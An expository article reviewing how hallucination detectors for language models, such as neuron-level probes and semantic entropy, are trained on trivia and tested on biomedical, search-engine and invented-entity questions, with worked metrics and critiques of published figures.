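# Testing hallucination detectors on biomedical questions and invented entities

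## What hallucination detectors are and how they are tested on new questions

In work on language models, a hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or made up. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. When asked the same question about the drug's target, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is incorrect. A hallucination detector is any method that scores how likely an answer is to be false.

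Researchers often develop detectors on general trivia because trivia questions are plentiful and have short answers that a program can check. But the people who most need a warning may be asking about drugs or genes. Researchers therefore run transfer tests, in which they apply a detector built on trivia, unchanged, to biomedical questions, search-engine queries and questions about things that do not exist. They disagree about how well detectors perform on these tests.

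They also define "hallucination" differently. Farquhar and colleagues study "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and exclude errors that a model repeats every time because its training data contained them. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) judge an answer against the information the model had access to. If a model trained up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host after the Paris games, they consider the answer out of date rather than a hallucination. Most detector tests use a cruder standard and count an answer as a hallucination when it disagrees with a reference answer.

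### Probes, and detectors that compare several answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To choose each token it passes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, through a stack of layers, and every layer contains a feed-forward network. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, write the network's computation on a hidden state x as

$$z = \sigma(W_{gate}\,x) \odot (W_{up}\,x), \qquad h = W_{down}\,z$$

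where each W is a table of learned weights, σ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of z is the activation of one neuron. The last step turns all the activations into the network's output h, so a neuron with a large activation pushes h further in that neuron's own fixed direction. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, worked with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google whose 34 layers hold 10,240 such neurons each, 348,160 in all.

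A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations, or the hidden state itself, and predicts whether the answer is false. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number a_j by a weight w_j, add up the products and convert the sum to a probability.

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j a_j)}}$$

To train a detector, a researcher puts questions to the language model, records its activations while it answers, and marks each answer true or false. An optimizer then adjusts the detector's weights, leaving the language model unchanged, until the detector's output p is high for false answers and low for true ones. With 348,160 weights and perhaps two thousand labelled answers, many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so researchers add a penalty on large weights. One common penalty, L1, drives nearly all the weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues named the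 few neurons that keep nonzero weights H-Neurons.

Other detectors need no labelled answers at all. Farquhar and colleagues put the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how far the answers differ in meaning. A second model compares the answers, and two of them go into the same cluster if each entails the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The semantic entropy is then

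$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

where P(c), in the simplest version, is the share of the ten answers that fall in cluster c. Ten answers that agree give 0. Six for KRAS G12C and four for G12D give 0.67, and ten that all differ give 2.30. A high value marks a probable hallucination. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, point to two weaknesses of all such sampling methods: they cost many generations per question, and they miss the cases where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. A probe needs only one answer and can in principle catch a steady error. What it has learned, though, depends on the labelled answers that it learned from.

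### The question sets

Hallucination detectors are usually trained on *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), a set of about 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question is what L. Frank Baum, author of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, called his home in Hollywood (Ozcot). In a sample of 200 answers, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, so the typical answer is a name or a short common phrase.

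NQ-Open comes from queries that people typed into Google. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) derived it from the larger Natural Questions collection by keeping only questions with answers of at most five tokens and discarding the accompanying documents. An example is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" (Zone Improvement Plan).

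BioASQ holds questions that biomedical experts wrote out of their own work. Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues (2023), in *BioASQ-QA*, count 4,721 of them by 2022, from 21 experts in fields such as pharmacology, genomics and psychiatry. They come in four types:

- Factoid questions ask for one entity: "Which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis?"
- List questions ask for several: "Which are the Raf kinase inhibitors?"
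- Yes/no questions: "Do CpG islands colocalise with transcription start sites?" (CpG islands are stretches of DNA rich in one pair of bases.)
- Summary questions need a paragraph: "How does dabigatran therapy affect aPTT in patients with atrial fibrillation?" (Dabigatran is a blood thinner and aPTT a measure of clotting time.)

For the first three types, the experts supply an "exact" answer, with as many synonyms as they can think of, and an "ideal" answer of one paragraph. Summary questions have only the ideal answer. BioASQ therefore differs from TriviaQA in question format as well as subject. A model that guesses has an even chance of getting a yes/no question right, and a summary question has no short answer to compare with the model's.

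Questions about invented entities have no true answer. Gao and colleagues, for instance, ask about a medicine that does not exist: "Who manufactures the medicine volor pri octacap?" Any manufacturer the model names is a hallucination, and the right response is to admit ignorance or say that there is no such drug.

### How an answer gets its label

Training and testing a probe both require a person or program to decide which answers are false. The method that takes the least work is string matching, in which a program ignores capitalization and punctuation and looks for the reference answer in the model's answer. Cavus and colleagues label answers this way, and *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) uses a similar rule. String matching fails when a correct answer uses wording that the reference lacks, which is a real risk in biomedicine. For example, BioASQ lists both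 "CaM kinase II" and "CAMK2" for one enzyme, and a program will mark a third spelling wrong.

A softer rule marks an answer correct if its word overlap with the reference is above a cut-off. Farquhar and colleagues used this rule for answers of a few words. For full-sentence answers, which share too few words with a short reference, they used GPT-4 to judge whether the two meant the same. *DRIFT* (2026), a detector study that uses TriviaQA and NQ-Open, likewise rejects string matching as unreliable and uses GPT-4o to judge every answer.

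The choice of labeling method can considerably change how good a detector appears. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that one simple detector's AUROC (explained below) fell by as much as 45.9% on NQ-Open when the labels came from a model judge instead of ROUGE, a word-overlap score.

Model judges also make labeling errors. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person label 900 answers and compared automatic labels with that person's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. A second person, who labeled 300 of the same answers, agreed with the first at 0.81. ROUGE, with a cut-off tuned for each answering model, reached only 0.35 to 0.47. GPT-5.4 as judge reached 0.02 to 0.31 with a prompt that treated anything missing from the reference as a hallucination,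 because it marked down correct answers that added a true fact. It reached 0.62 to 0.78 with a prompt that asked for contradictions and false details. None of the 900 answers came from BioASQ, so these results may not apply to expert biomedical questions.

Researchers must also decide how to label refusals. Cavus and colleagues count an explicit refusal as incorrect, Gao and colleagues excluded refusals from their training data, and Bang and colleagues consider a refusal the right response to a question about an invented entity. A probe trained with refusals labeled as incorrect may partly learn to recognize "I don't know", which is not really a hallucination in the ordinary sense.

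### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten answers, of which three are false:

| Score | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is | false | true | false | false | true | true | true | true | true | true |

The researcher needs a threshold to turn scores into yes-or-no judgments. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the first two answers as hallucinations. It correctly classifies one of the three hallucinations and six of the seven correct answers.

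Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, here 7 out of 10, or 0.70. A detector that never flagged anything would also score 0.70, because seven of the ten answers are correct.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of hallucinations caught and the share of correct answers passed, which here gives (1/3 + 6/7)/2, or about 0.60. The detector that flags nothing gets 0.50.

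The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. The example contains 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. The false answer at 0.90 scores higher than all seven correct ones, and those at 0.45 and 0.40 each score higher than six, so the AUROC is 19/21, about 0.90.

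The same detector scores 0.70, 0.60 or 0.90, depending on the metric. It ranks answers well, but its threshold is poorly placed. Moving the threshold to 0.38 would raise accuracy to 0.90 and balanced accuracy to 0.93 without changing the AUROC. This also happens in practice. When Cavus and colleagues took a probe trained on NQ-Open and tested it on BioASQ, it had an AUROC of 0.809 and a balanced accuracy of 0.540. Such a probe still ranks biomedical answers fairly well, but it is of little use at its old threshold.

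### Why a test on more of the same questions is not enough

The simplest check on a trained probe is an in-domain test, in which the researcher holds back some of the TriviaQA questions from training and scores the probe on them. A good result shows that the probe did more than memorize its training answers, but little else, because the held-back questions have the same authors, style, prompt and labelling rule as the training questions.

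Lee and colleagues describe one habit of this kind. Unlike people who type queries into a search engine, people who write trivia already know the answer and tend to leave hints in the question, such as the clause that identifies Baum as the author of the Oz book. A hypothetical model might get trivia questions right when they contain many hints and wrong when they contain few. A probe could then score well by detecting how many hints a question contains, without any information about whether the answer is true. On held-back trivia it might do as well as a probe that tracked falsehood, but on NQ-Open, where hints are scarce, its score would fall towards 0.5. An in-domain score cannot rule out this possibility.

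Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, found a real case of the same problem. They trained confidence estimators on early snapshots of a model and tested them on later snapshots, after the model had learned more. Estimators with equal scores on one snapshot could behave very differently on another. They attribute this to the fact that very many functions fit a single snapshot, but only some of them use features that last.

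Transfer tests are more informative, but their results can be ambiguous. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) suggests that a probe may fail on a new question set because the set contains different types of hallucination, or because it differs in artifacts such as prompt templates, formatting and label conventions. Success is also ambiguous, because two sets of short factual questions with the same labelling rule may share some of these artifacts.

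### How BioASQ came to stand beside TriviaQA

These older datasets were all created for purposes other than testing for hallucination. BioASQ started in 2012 as a yearly competition for systems that index and search the biomedical literature. Detector studies usually cite the 2015 paper *An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering* for it. Joshi and colleagues intended TriviaQA as a test of reading comprehension, with documents supplied, and Lee and colleagues intended NQ-Open for work on document retrieval.

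Farquhar and colleagues used all three in a 2024 *Nature* paper, along with SQuAD (general-knowledge questions based on Wikipedia passages) and SVAMP (elementary-school maths problems). They withheld the supporting passages, since models that could read them made too few mistakes to study, and drew 400 training and 400 test questions from each set. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task. They also tested a linear probe on the model's final hidden state, which averaged 0.687 and did worse when its training and test questions came from different sets.

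That result was evidence against probes, or at least against that probe. Gao and colleagues then reused TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ to test a probe on individual neurons, with BioASQ as the unfamiliar domain, and added the invented entities. Cavus and colleagues also used the three older datasets. Wang and colleagues used BioASQ only to test transfer, because it was too small to train on as well.

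This work has produced three views. Gao and colleagues argue that a probe trained on trivia detects a general sign of hallucination that also appears in biomedical answers and answers about invented entities. Vaddi and Vaddi argue that different domains involve different neurons, so a detector must be calibrated separately for each domain. Cavus and colleagues and the medical study *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) support the intermediate view that domains share part of the signal and that many overlapping neurons carry it.

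## The view that a detector trained on trivia works on other questions

A detector trained on trivia can work on biomedical questions only if the model's internal activity has something in common when it gets either kind wrong. Gao and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Training on ordinary text rewards a model for fluent continuations whether or not they are true, so the model learns to guess plausibly when it lacks a fact. They regard such guessing as a form of "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user's request even when doing so compromises truth or safety. This account doesn't depend on the subject of the question. If a model uses the same internal process to guess at a quiz question about a house in Hollywood and a doctor's question about a kinase inhibitor, the neurons involved should help detect wrong answers to both.

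The H-Neurons study is the best evidence for this view. For each of six models from three families, it trained one probe on TriviaQA alone and tested it unchanged on NQ-Open and BioASQ.

### How the H-Neuron probe works

Gao and colleagues first sample ten answers to each TriviaQA question, with enough randomness that a model unsure of the answer will often give different ones. They keep a question only if all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong, because a single answer could be right or wrong by chance. They also drop questions that the model declined to answer. This leaves 1,000 questions with all right answers and 1,000 with all wrong answers.

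The filter accepts a question whether the model gives ten different wrong names for Baum's house or the same wrong name ten times. The training set can therefore mix consistent errors with the arbitrary ones that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. It contains no questions that the model gets right seven times in ten, although many such questions will come up when a detector is deployed.

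GPT-4o then marks the tokens that carry the factual claim. In "L. Frank Baum called his Hollywood home Ozcot", it marks the tokens of "Ozcot". The other words would be much the same in a false answer, so including them would weaken any signal.

Gao and colleagues next measure how much each neuron contributes at each token, using CETT ("cumulative errors of tail truncation"). They don't rely on activation alone because a neuron with a large activation may still hardly change the network's output if its outgoing weights are small. Zhang, Song and colleagues devised CETT in *ReLU² Wins* (2024) to find out how many neurons a model can skip to save computation. They added up all the neuron outputs below a certain size and divided the length of the sum by the length of the network's full output. In LLaMA-2 7B, the weakest 70% of neurons had a CETT of only about 0.2, and skipping them lowered the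 model's benchmark performance by about 1%.

Gao and colleagues apply the ratio to one neuron at a time. If neuron j has activation $z_{j,t}$ at token t, and $w_j$ is the fixed direction in which it pushes the network's output $h_t$, then

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\|z_{j,t}\,w_j\|_2}{\|h_t\|_2} = \frac{|z_{j,t}|\;\|w_j\|_2}{\|h_t\|_2}$$

where ‖·‖₂ is the length of a vector. Suppose a network has just two active neurons, one of which adds (3, 0) to the output and the other (0, 4). The output is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the neurons have CETTs of 0.6 and 0.8. These add up to 1.4. CETT is therefore not literally a share of the output, though Gao and colleagues describe it as a fraction of the information flow. It also ignores the sign of the activation. A neuron gets the same value whether it pushes the output forwards or backwards along its direction.

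An answer may have dozens of tokens, and the probe needs a fixed number of inputs. For each neuron they therefore take two averages, one over the set A of answer tokens and one over all the other tokens in the response T:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CETT}}_{j,\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t}, \qquad \overline{\mathrm{CETT}}_{j,\text{other}} = \frac{1}{|T \setminus A|}\sum_{t \in T \setminus A}\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t}$$

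Each response yields two lists of numbers, one for the answer tokens and one for the other tokens, with one entry per neuron. Each list is a separate training example. The answer-token lists from hallucinated responses are labeled y = 1, and all other lists are labeled y = 0. The 2,000 responses therefore give 4,000 examples, 1,000 of them positive. Including the answer-token lists from correct responses as negatives should keep out neurons that respond to any factual claim, true or false, and including the other-token lists should keep out neurons that respond to grammar or style.

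The printed equation for the labels contradicts this. It assigns y = 1 to the answer tokens of faithful responses and y = 0 to those of hallucinated ones. A sentence at the start of the method section has the same reversal, describing the target neurons as more active on faithful outputs. Under the equation, a probe would have to separate correct answers from a class that combines false answers with filler words, so it might select quite different neurons, not just the same ones with opposite signs. The rest of the paper treats the probe's output as the probability of hallucination, which fits the prose description of the labels, so the equation is probably a misprint. Anyone reimplementing the method should follow that description.

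The classifier is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Training finds the weights θ that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda\,\|\theta\|_1$$

where p_i is the predicted probability for example i and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons. Gao and colleagues choose it by trying several values and maximizing the sum of two scores: the probe's accuracy on held-out answers, and the language model's own performance on TriviaQA when they switch the selected neurons off. The second score matters for their other experiments, in which amplifying H-Neurons generally made models more compliant with false premises and harmful requests. It also means that they did not tune the probe for detection alone, so a probe built only to detect might do somewhat better.

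In the method section, they call only neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. Larger contributions from these neurons raise the predicted probability of hallucination. Very few neurons qualify, about 35 of the 348,160 (0.10 per thousand) in Gemma 3 4B.

### Accuracy on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ

The tests are harder than the training because Gao and colleagues sample one answer per question, so they no longer screen out questions that the model gets right only some of the time. They keep equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, so guessing scores 50%. They give the probe only the answer-token list. For comparison, they train a linear classifier on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the random-neuron result in parentheses. The last row is the mean of the six models.

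| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) |
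| Mean | 78.8 (62.4) | 68.8 (57.2) | 71.4 (58.3) |

The probes' accuracy falls by an average of 7.4 points from TriviaQA to BioASQ and 10.0 points from TriviaQA to NQ-Open. Guessing would score 50%, and the probes keep about three quarters of their advantage over guessing on BioASQ and about two thirds on NQ-Open. They beat random neurons in all 18 comparisons, and by more than 10 points in 16 of them. The results vary far more on questions about invented entities, from 43.1% to 96.7%.

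Accuracy depends on a threshold, so the probes' thresholds transferred from trivia as well as their rankings. That is a stronger result than a good AUROC, which measures only ranking. The probes are still far from a usable warning system. If the error rate were the same for hallucinated and correct answers, a detector with 71.4% accuracy would miss about 29 of every 100 hallucinated biomedical answers and wrongly flag about 29 of every 100 correct ones.

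In each of the three families, the larger model's probe scores higher on TriviaQA than the smaller model's, but it also loses more on both of the other sets. On NQ-Open, for example, the probe for Llama-3.3-70B loses 15.5 points, compared with 6.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. With only three pairs, this may be chance, but it doesn't support the hope that the signal becomes more general as models grow.

The random-neuron comparison shows that selecting neurons helps when a probe is limited to a few dozen, but it does not show that the other neurons lack the signal. Random neurons do better than guessing on all three datasets, and *NeuroActiSep* (2026), another study of detection from feed-forward neurons, found that random sets of neurons became competitive with selected ones as the number of neurons grew.

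Gao and colleagues also tested the probes on the six models' base versions, which had not yet been instruction-tuned into assistants. Instruction tuning can shift the size of activations and make the old threshold unreliable, so they reported AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It was well above 0.5 for all six models on all three question sets, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models. In most of the models, the H-Neurons' weights changed relatively little during instruction tuning. Both findings fit the idea that the signal comes from learning to predict text, and are evidence against it being a by-product of one company's assistant training.

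### What NQ-Open does to the idea of a domain

The probes scored lower on NQ-Open than on BioASQ in five of the six models, all except Mistral-Small, though in Gemma-3-4B the difference was only 0.3 points, which is too small to mean much. If the subject of the questions determined how well a probe transfers, the probes should have scored higher on NQ-Open, because its questions are about general knowledge, like trivia, while many of BioASQ's are about genes and drugs.

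Gao and colleagues classify NQ-Open inconsistently. They call it in-domain when presenting their results, because it and TriviaQA both draw on Wikipedia, but list it with BioASQ as out-of-distribution when describing the evaluation. Each label has some justification, because the two datasets take their facts from the same source, but search-engine users wrote NQ-Open's questions and quiz enthusiasts wrote TriviaQA's.

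NQ-Open may be hard for any probe. Cavus and colleagues trained a probe on each question set and tested it on held-out questions from the same set. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.974 on BioASQ, 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.628 on NQ-Open. The probe trained on NQ-Open did better on BioASQ than on NQ-Open itself. Cavus and colleagues suggest that answers to open-domain questions vary more and give a probe less to learn from.

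Faulty labels could also contribute. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) cites an estimate that about half of the questions in Natural Questions, the parent collection of NQ-Open, are ambiguous. It also analyzes questions for which human raters accepted an answer missing from the reference, and about a fifth of these refer ambiguously to an entity or event. *AmbigQA* (2020) found that for 33.9% of NQ-Open's test questions, most annotators had given no short answer. The training and development questions each had a single annotator, so the reference may omit a second acceptable answer.

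A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If a probe's true accuracy is a, and a share e of the test labels are wrong at random, the accuracy that a researcher measures is

$$a' = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

Suppose the probes were as accurate on NQ-Open as on TriviaQA, so that a = 0.788. The measured figure would still fall to 0.688 if e were about 0.17, so wrong labels on about one answer in six would explain the whole fall, with no loss of signal. This calculation assumes that TriviaQA's labels are perfect and that the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores, which is surely too simple, but the required error rate is not absurd for a question set with so much ambiguity.

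A probe's score on new questions depends on both how much of its signal carries over and how well any probe can do on those questions. Separating the two takes a second probe trained on the new questions. Gao and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA, but for Gemma 3 4B, the figures from Cavus and colleagues can serve as a rough substitute. Their BioASQ probe had a balanced accuracy of 91.6% on BioASQ, about 20 points above the trivia-trained probe's 71.0%. Their NQ-Open probe reached 62.9% on NQ-Open, below the trivia-trained probe's 70.7%. By this standard, the trivia-trained probe falls short on BioASQ, but its transfer to NQ-Open looks complete.

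The comparison is rough, because Cavus and colleagues scored only questions on which ten sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, and they treated refusals differently. Even so, it reverses the order of the two sets. The drop from the TriviaQA score is a poor measure of how far a domain is from trivia, and the 7.4-point drop on BioASQ may understate what a biomedical user loses by relying on a detector trained on trivia.

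### From successful transfer to a general signal

Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons capture general patterns of hallucination rather than artifacts of particular datasets. An artifact of TriviaQA, such as the hints that quiz writers leave in their questions, should help a probe only on TriviaQA. The probes also work on NQ-Open and BioASQ, so they must be using something besides such artifacts.

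This is a good argument against artifacts found only in TriviaQA, but it doesn't rule out artifacts that all three sets share. In every set, the probe receives only the span that states the answer, sampled under the same settings. If wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in all three, a probe that tracked length would transfer too. The random-neuron baseline doesn't rule this out, because random neurons could also pick up length. Inferring a general signal therefore requires assuming that no such shared feature accounts for most of the transfer.

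The drops in accuracy also complicate the conclusion. A linear probe adds up many small pieces of evidence, some of which can be general and others specific to trivia. A probe that uses both kinds would be expected to score above chance on BioASQ, so its signal need not be entirely general or entirely a dataset artifact.

A more direct way to test for artifacts is to see how well a program can predict the model's errors from the wording of the question alone. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, made this comparison for a probe that works before the model has written anything. They recorded the hidden state h at the last token of each question, for six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and then checked whether the model went on to answer correctly. Their probe is even simpler than a logistic regression. It takes the average hidden state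 for questions answered correctly, $\mu_{true}$, and for those answered wrongly, $\mu_{false}$, and scores a new question by its position along the line between them:

$$w = \mu_{true} - \mu_{false}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\|w\|}$$

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages. A high score predicts a correct answer.

They trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on questions generated from public tables, such as which country Hungerford is in, what year Thabo Mbeki was born, or which country won a particular Olympic gold medal. For comparison, they trained classifiers on a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, and asked each model to state its own confidence. On TriviaQA, a text-based classifier did slightly better than the probe. On the new questions, the probe did better than all the other methods, by 5 to 18 AUROC points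 on cities, 10 to 22 on birth years and 4 to 15 on medals.

One would expect this pattern if the text-based classifiers had learned patterns specific to the trivia set while the probe had picked up something about what the model knows. The result addresses the artifact objection more directly than the random-neuron comparison does, at least for artifacts in the wording of questions. But it concerns a different probe, and none of the test questions were biomedical.

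The trivia-trained probe also worked on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, beating the best rival by 28 to 39 points. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, it stayed near chance, and more training data did not help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction they found represents factual correctness and that success in mathematical reasoning depends on something else. A simpler explanation may be that a model often goes wrong partway through a multi-step solution, so its state at the end of the question could not reveal the error.

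### Probes trained on long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used probes to read a model's hidden states as it wrote, and the probes did generalize to mathematics. The team asked models for long, detailed responses on topics such as viral DNA replication and landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, citations and similar items in each response and searched the web to check them. The team counted an entity as hallucinated if the search didn't support it, even when there was too little information to decide, so some true but obscure details will be wrongly labelled as hallucinated. A person who independently checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them.

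The linear probe takes the hidden state near the top of the model and gives each token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity. The entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. This suits a phrase like "born in 2002", where the last digits may be the only false part.

The main experiment used a mixture of long responses and TriviaQA answers for training. The medical prompts in HealthBench and the mathematics problems in MATH were used only for testing. The table gives AUROC for the linear probe and for semantic entropy, which compares several sampled answers.

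| Test set | Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | Semantic entropy, Llama-3.1-8B | Probe, Llama-3.3-70B | Semantic entropy, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.854 | 0.719 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.856 | 0.654 | 0.873 | 0.604 |
| TriviaQA | 0.918 | 0.910 | 0.948 | 0.810 |
| MATH | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

The probe scores as high on HealthBench as on LongFact, so it did no worse on an unfamiliar set of medical prompts. However, its training prompts included medical topics. The result is encouraging for anyone who can train a detector on a broad mixture of prompts, but it provides little evidence about detectors trained only on trivia.

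The result on MATH is more surprising, because its solutions contain no names or citations to check and the probe was not trained specifically on mathematics problems. Obeso and colleagues take it as a sign that the probe learned to detect something broader than invented entities, perhaps correctness in general. Two details weaken that reading. In the smaller model, semantic entropy, which needs no training, did slightly better than the probe. And because a solution has no marked entities, its score is the highest probability the probe gives to any token. A longer solution has more chances to produce a high value, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so length alone could account for part of the AUROC.

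TriviaQA is not a transfer test in this table, because it was in the training mixture. Obeso and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, training one probe only on long responses and another only on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the probe trained on long responses came within 0.05 AUROC of the one trained on trivia, even though its training data contained no short quiz answers. The test was fairly easy, because it included only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

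They also tested probes on text written by other models, using a stronger variant that also trains small changes to the model. On another model's responses, a probe's AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that achieved by the other model's own probe. This is unexpected, because a detector that runs on one model has no access to the knowledge another model had or lacked when it wrote a sentence. Part of the signal must come from how the reading model processes the text, which the idea that H-Neurons register a model's own guessing does not explain.

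The experiment on Llama-3.1-8B also took a probe trained only on TriviaQA and tested it on long responses. Its AUROC was about 0.10 lower than that of a probe trained on long responses, and the gap remained at every training-set size tested. The TriviaQA probe did learn something useful for other kinds of answer, but if a general signal exists, short quiz answers seem to be poor training data for detecting it.

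## The view that detectors learn one domain at a time

A language model may make errors in different ways on different subjects. If it stores facts about court cases in one set of neurons and facts about films in another, failures to recall them could show up in different neurons. A probe trained on film trivia would then weight the wrong neurons for legal questions. Vaddi and Vaddi argue for this view. Gao and colleagues had trained every probe on TriviaQA, so their results could not show whether probes trained on other subjects would transfer better. Vaddi and Vaddi trained a separate probe on each of six domains and tested every probe on all six.

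### The six-domain experiment

| Domain | Dataset | What the model has to do | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question | Free text |
| Law | CaseHOLD | Identify a case's holding (the court's ruling on a point of law) | One of five options |
| Finance | FinancialPhraseBank | Classify the sentiment of a financial text | One of three labels |
| Science | ARC-Challenge | Answer a grade-school science question | One of four options |
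| Morality | ETHICS (commonsense part) | Make a moral judgment | One of two labels |
| Code | Devign | Decide whether a piece of code has a security flaw | One of two labels |

The experiments used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3.5-mini, Nemotron-Mini-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model received 1,000 questions from each dataset, and a program compared its answers with the reference answers. Any answer that didn't match counted as a hallucination.

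For each answer, they recorded a score for every feed-forward neuron, adapted from CETT, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, as in the original study. They then scored each probe on held-out answers from its own domain and, unchanged, on answers from the other five. This gives 36 AUROCs per model, or 180 in all. If T[i, j] is the AUROC of the probe trained on domain i and tested on domain j, the transfer gap over D = 6 domains is

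$$\Delta = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} T[i,i] \;-\; \frac{1}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} T[i,j]$$

The mean AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, a gap of 0.220. A permutation test shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times and recomputed the gap each time. Fewer than one in 1,000 shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one, which would be unlikely if domains made no difference. The gap was 0.160 for Llama, 0.198 for Nemotron, 0.201 for Qwen, 0.247 for Mistral and 0.294 for Phi, with no clear trend by model size.

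The next table gives the mean AUROC over the five models. Each row is a probe and each column a test domain.

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (TriviaQA) | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
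| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The trivia-trained probe did well on new trivia questions, scoring 0.861, but its scores in the five other domains ranged from 0.510 on code to 0.634 on moral judgments. Its average across those five was 0.589, and the probes trained on other domains averaged slightly less on the domains they hadn't seen. No single domain in this experiment produced a probe that would be much use on the rest.

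### How much of the signal is lost

Vaddi and Vaddi write that a transferred probe loses about 28% of its discriminative power. They get this figure by dividing the gap by the within-domain score (0.220/0.783). But guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, not 0, so by this method a probe reduced to pure guessing would have lost only 36% of its power. The loss should be measured from 0.5:

$$\frac{0.783-0.563}{0.783-0.5} = \frac{0.220}{0.283} \approx 0.78$$

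The probes lost about 78% of their advantage over guessing. The corrected figure supports domain-specific detectors considerably more strongly than the published one.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, similarly recommends reading every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score a detector can reach using simple features of the input, such as its wording, without the model's internal activity, and it can be well above chance. Vaddi and Vaddi did not measure this floor, so part of the 0.783 may come from the wording of the questions.

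In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) also report that every method they analyzed was close to random on unfamiliar data. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that existing detectors generalize poorly across domains. Their examples include SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on hidden states.

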